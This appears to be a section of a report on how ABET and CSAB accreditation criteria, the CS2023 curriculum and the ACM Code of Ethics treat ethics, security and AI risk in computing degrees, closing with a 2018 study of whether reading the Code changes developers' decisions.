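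CSAB connects ABET to the societies that write the curriculum guidelines, because ACM and the IEEE Computer Society are both members of CSAB. According to CSAB, new program criteria usually start with ABET's member societies. One of ABET's commissions must then approve them, and the Computing Area Delegation makes the final decision for computing degrees. The public can comment during this process. During an earlier revision, CSAB planned to seek comments from ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and their education boards.

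Some of the same people work on both the curriculum guidelines and accreditation. Rajendra Raj, who co-chaired the CS2023 task force, also worked with CSAB and ABET's computing commission. In about 2021, while the task force was still working, CSAB expected ABET to update its computer science criteria within two years based on the task force's conclusions.

### The requirements for 2026–27

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) lists five outcomes that graduates of every computing degree must achieve. The fourth is the ability to recognise professional responsibilities and to use "legal and ethical principles" when making decisions at work.

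The curriculum must also include two related topics:

- the principles and practices of security and privacy in computing;
- the "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society".

ABET sets no minimum number of hours for either topic, although it requires a computer science degree to include at least 40 semester credit hours of computer science and 15 of mathematics and statistics. (A credit hour is roughly one hour of class a week for a semester.) A department could cover the impacts of computing in a whole course or in a few lectures, whereas CS2023 recommends 18 classroom hours for the SEP area alone.

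ABET is stricter than CS2023 about results. It requires a department to regularly assess how far its students achieve each outcome, document its methods, and use the findings to improve the programme. The department therefore needs some evidence that its students can make ethical judgments, while one that follows CS2023 can simply teach the hours. But ABET lets departments choose the evidence, so a department could set an essay on a data breach every year and never ask its students about AI.

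The computer science criteria require substantial coverage of algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development. They also require exposure to computer architecture, information management (including databases), networks, operating systems, and parallel computing. AI is in neither list, so a student can earn an accredited computer science degree without studying AI or its risks.

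Some other computing degrees have requirements on ethics or risk beyond the general criteria:

| Degree title | Accredited bachelor's degrees | Additional requirements on ethics or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 438 | None |
| Information technology | 94 | Selecting and administering secure technology |
| Information systems | 74 | None |
| Cybersecurity | 42 | Risk, adversarial thinking, privacy, effects of security on society |
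| Data science | 6 | Data ethics, including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness; privacy, security and stewardship |

Algorithmic fairness is compulsory in six accredited data science degrees and optional in 438 computer science degrees, although graduates of both may build the same kinds of system. Bias and fairness are CS Core topics in CS2023, but ABET's reviewers do not check whether a department follows CS2023.

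ABET has also dropped one subject that CS2023 requires. It adopted official definitions of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2023). In October 2024, ABET (2024) proposed making them compulsory topics in computing degrees, in a form "consistent with the institution's mission", and opened the proposal for public comment. Four months later the board had removed every reference to these topics from the criteria, as Moody (2025) reported in *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards*. In an email that Moody quoted, ABET officials attributed the decision to "heightened scrutiny of higher education and accreditation", including recent American directives and legislation.

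The current criteria require institutions to foster a "respectful environment", where everyone is treated fairly and with dignity. ABET had proposed a definition of this term in 2023, so it did not invent the phrase as a substitute. The requirement concerns how a department treats its students and staff, and does not require it to teach anything. CS2023 still has a unit on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, with two CS Core hours. A department can teach those hours without risking its accreditation, but ABET will not check whether it does.

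### Attempts to add AI

The update that CSAB had expected reached the proposal stage in October 2024, and ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2024) included it among the changes open for comment. It would have required computer science degrees to include substantial coverage of AI and software engineering, and some exposure to specialised platforms, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. The first five subjects correspond to knowledge areas in CS2023, and sustainability is an SEP unit.

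After reviewing the public feedback, CSAB's board voted on 1 February 2025 not to advance any of the changes. The Computing Area Delegation formally dropped the proposal on 24 October 2025, according to CSAB (2025).

CSAB rejected the whole package, so the vote does not show that departments objected to AI in particular. Six new subjects would have been a heavy burden for a small department. The proposal would have ensured that every accredited computer science graduate took some AI, giving lecturers an obvious place to discuss its harms. But it would not have guaranteed any teaching about risk, because a department could have provided "substantial coverage" of AI with search algorithms and neural networks alone.

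Accreditation for degrees in AI itself is moving faster. In October 2024 ABET made CSAB the lead society for degrees with AI or machine learning in their titles. A year later ABET released draft criteria for comment, with "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. The computing commission approved a revised version in July 2026, and CSAB (2026) expected the Computing Area Delegation to give final approval in a November vote.

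In the revised version, CSAB changed the topic to "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". It also added evaluation to the technical outcome, which in the first draft covered only the design and implementation of AI solutions. Both changes bring the criteria closer to system safety, since a student who learns to evaluate an AI system might test how it fails. However, the text does not define "responsible AI", so one department could use the topic to teach alignment and human control while another limits it to privacy and bias. The text also sets aside no credit hours for the topic. The minimum of 42 credit hours must cover all seven fundamental topics, more advanced AI and at least one application.

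In the same month the computing commission approved a proposal that would affect all computing degrees. The general criteria already require students to learn the techniques, skills and tools necessary for computing practice, and the proposal would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to that item. Final action is due in autumn 2027, according to CSAB. New criteria usually take effect a year after approval, so this change would probably apply from autumn 2028.

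The new words most likely refer to using AI tools. The proposal would place them beside techniques and skills, not in the separate item on the impacts of computing. A lecturer could satisfy them by teaching students to check chatbot-written code, keep confidential data out of prompts and disclose the help they received. These habits are useful, and checking generated code can prevent some dangerous faults, but a student could learn them all without considering whether an AI system might discriminate against people or escape its operators' control. A department could interpret "responsible use" more broadly, but the proposal would not require it to.

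CSAB's changes to the computer science criteria, proposed at the same time, do not mention AI either. They would replace the terms "substantial coverage" and "exposure to", and they refer to "additional fundamental topics in computer science that provide breadth". A department could choose AI as one of these topics.

Another July proposal, which could matter more for ethics, would define professional responsibilities as obligations to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". The fourth outcome already requires graduates to recognise their professional responsibilities, so the definition would give codes such as ACM's a formal place in accreditation, though the proposal does not name a particular code.

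### The ACM Code

ACM adopted its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018, replacing a version from 1992. The Code addresses all computing professionals, including students and teachers, but binds only ACM members. Anyone can report a suspected violation by a member to ACM, which can investigate and impose sanctions. At most, ACM can end someone's membership and exclude them from its activities. It cannot stop them from working as a programmer, because most programming jobs require no licence. The Code is therefore much weaker than the rules for doctors, who can lose the right to practise.

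Principle 1.2 requires computing professionals to avoid harm, which includes unjustified injury, disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment. If a system causes unintended harm, those responsible must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Professionals should also analyse a system's emergent properties, meaning the possibly unplanned behaviour that arises from the combination of its parts.

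ACM members must report signs of risk that could lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle, although the Code warns that careless reporting can itself do damage. CS2023 lists whistleblowing only as a KA Core topic, so someone could graduate, join ACM and accept this duty without having studied when or how to carry it out.

Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks. For machine learning systems, it calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing risks. If professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".

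This rule is demanding for machine learning because a model can behave differently when its users or their data change. For example, a hospital might install a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the program might become unreliable after the hospital starts treating a different group of patients. To satisfy the Code, someone would have to keep checking the predictions after installation, and the hospital would need a way to withdraw the program.

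CS2023 prepares graduates for only part of this work. The CS Core includes bias and basic risk assessment, but managing a product's risks and most of the material on trust in AI systems are only in the KA Core. A new graduate may be able to spot a biased data set but not know how to monitor a model after release or decide when to withdraw it.

The rule on unpredictable systems also comes closer to advanced-AI risk than anything in the CS Core. The Code does not mention misaligned goals or loss of human control, but its condition for deployment depends on whether developers can predict the risks, whatever the type of harm. Developers who could not predict how an autonomous agent would pursue its goals would have to keep reassessing it or not release it. A lecturer could use this rule to introduce loss of control in an ordinary ethics class.

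Principle 3.7, one of a group for people in leadership roles, covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure in fields such as commerce, government, healthcare and education. Leaders must set policies for fair access and monitor how much society depends on their systems, because their responsibilities may change as adoption grows. For example, a company might launch a chatbot as a writing aid and later find that clinics use it to advise patients. Under this principle, the company could not excuse itself by saying it never meant the chatbot for medicine. Where no suitable standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that they are developed.

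The other two societies behind CS2023 have similar commitments. The IEEE's code of ethics requires members to put public safety, health and welfare first and to disclose dangers promptly. They should also improve public understanding of the effects of new technologies, including intelligent systems. AAAI adapted its code largely from ACM's. Under a joint 1999 code from ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, software engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe.

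### Whether reading the Code changes decisions

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of the ACM Code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Explicitly telling some participants to consider the Code had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

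The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a department can improve its graduates' decisions just by handing out the Code, but much weaker evidence against teaching the Code properly, because the participants saw it only briefly. A course could have students apply it to several cases and defend their conclusions. With 168 people divided between two groups, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. It measured answers to written scenarios, which may differ from what developers do when a deadline is close and a manager wants to launch.

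The result also matters for ABET's proposed definition of professional responsibilities. If ABET adopts it, some departments may try to show that students meet the fourth outcome by testing whether they can recall a code of ethics. A better test would ask students to find the risks in an unfamiliar system and decide whether to release it.
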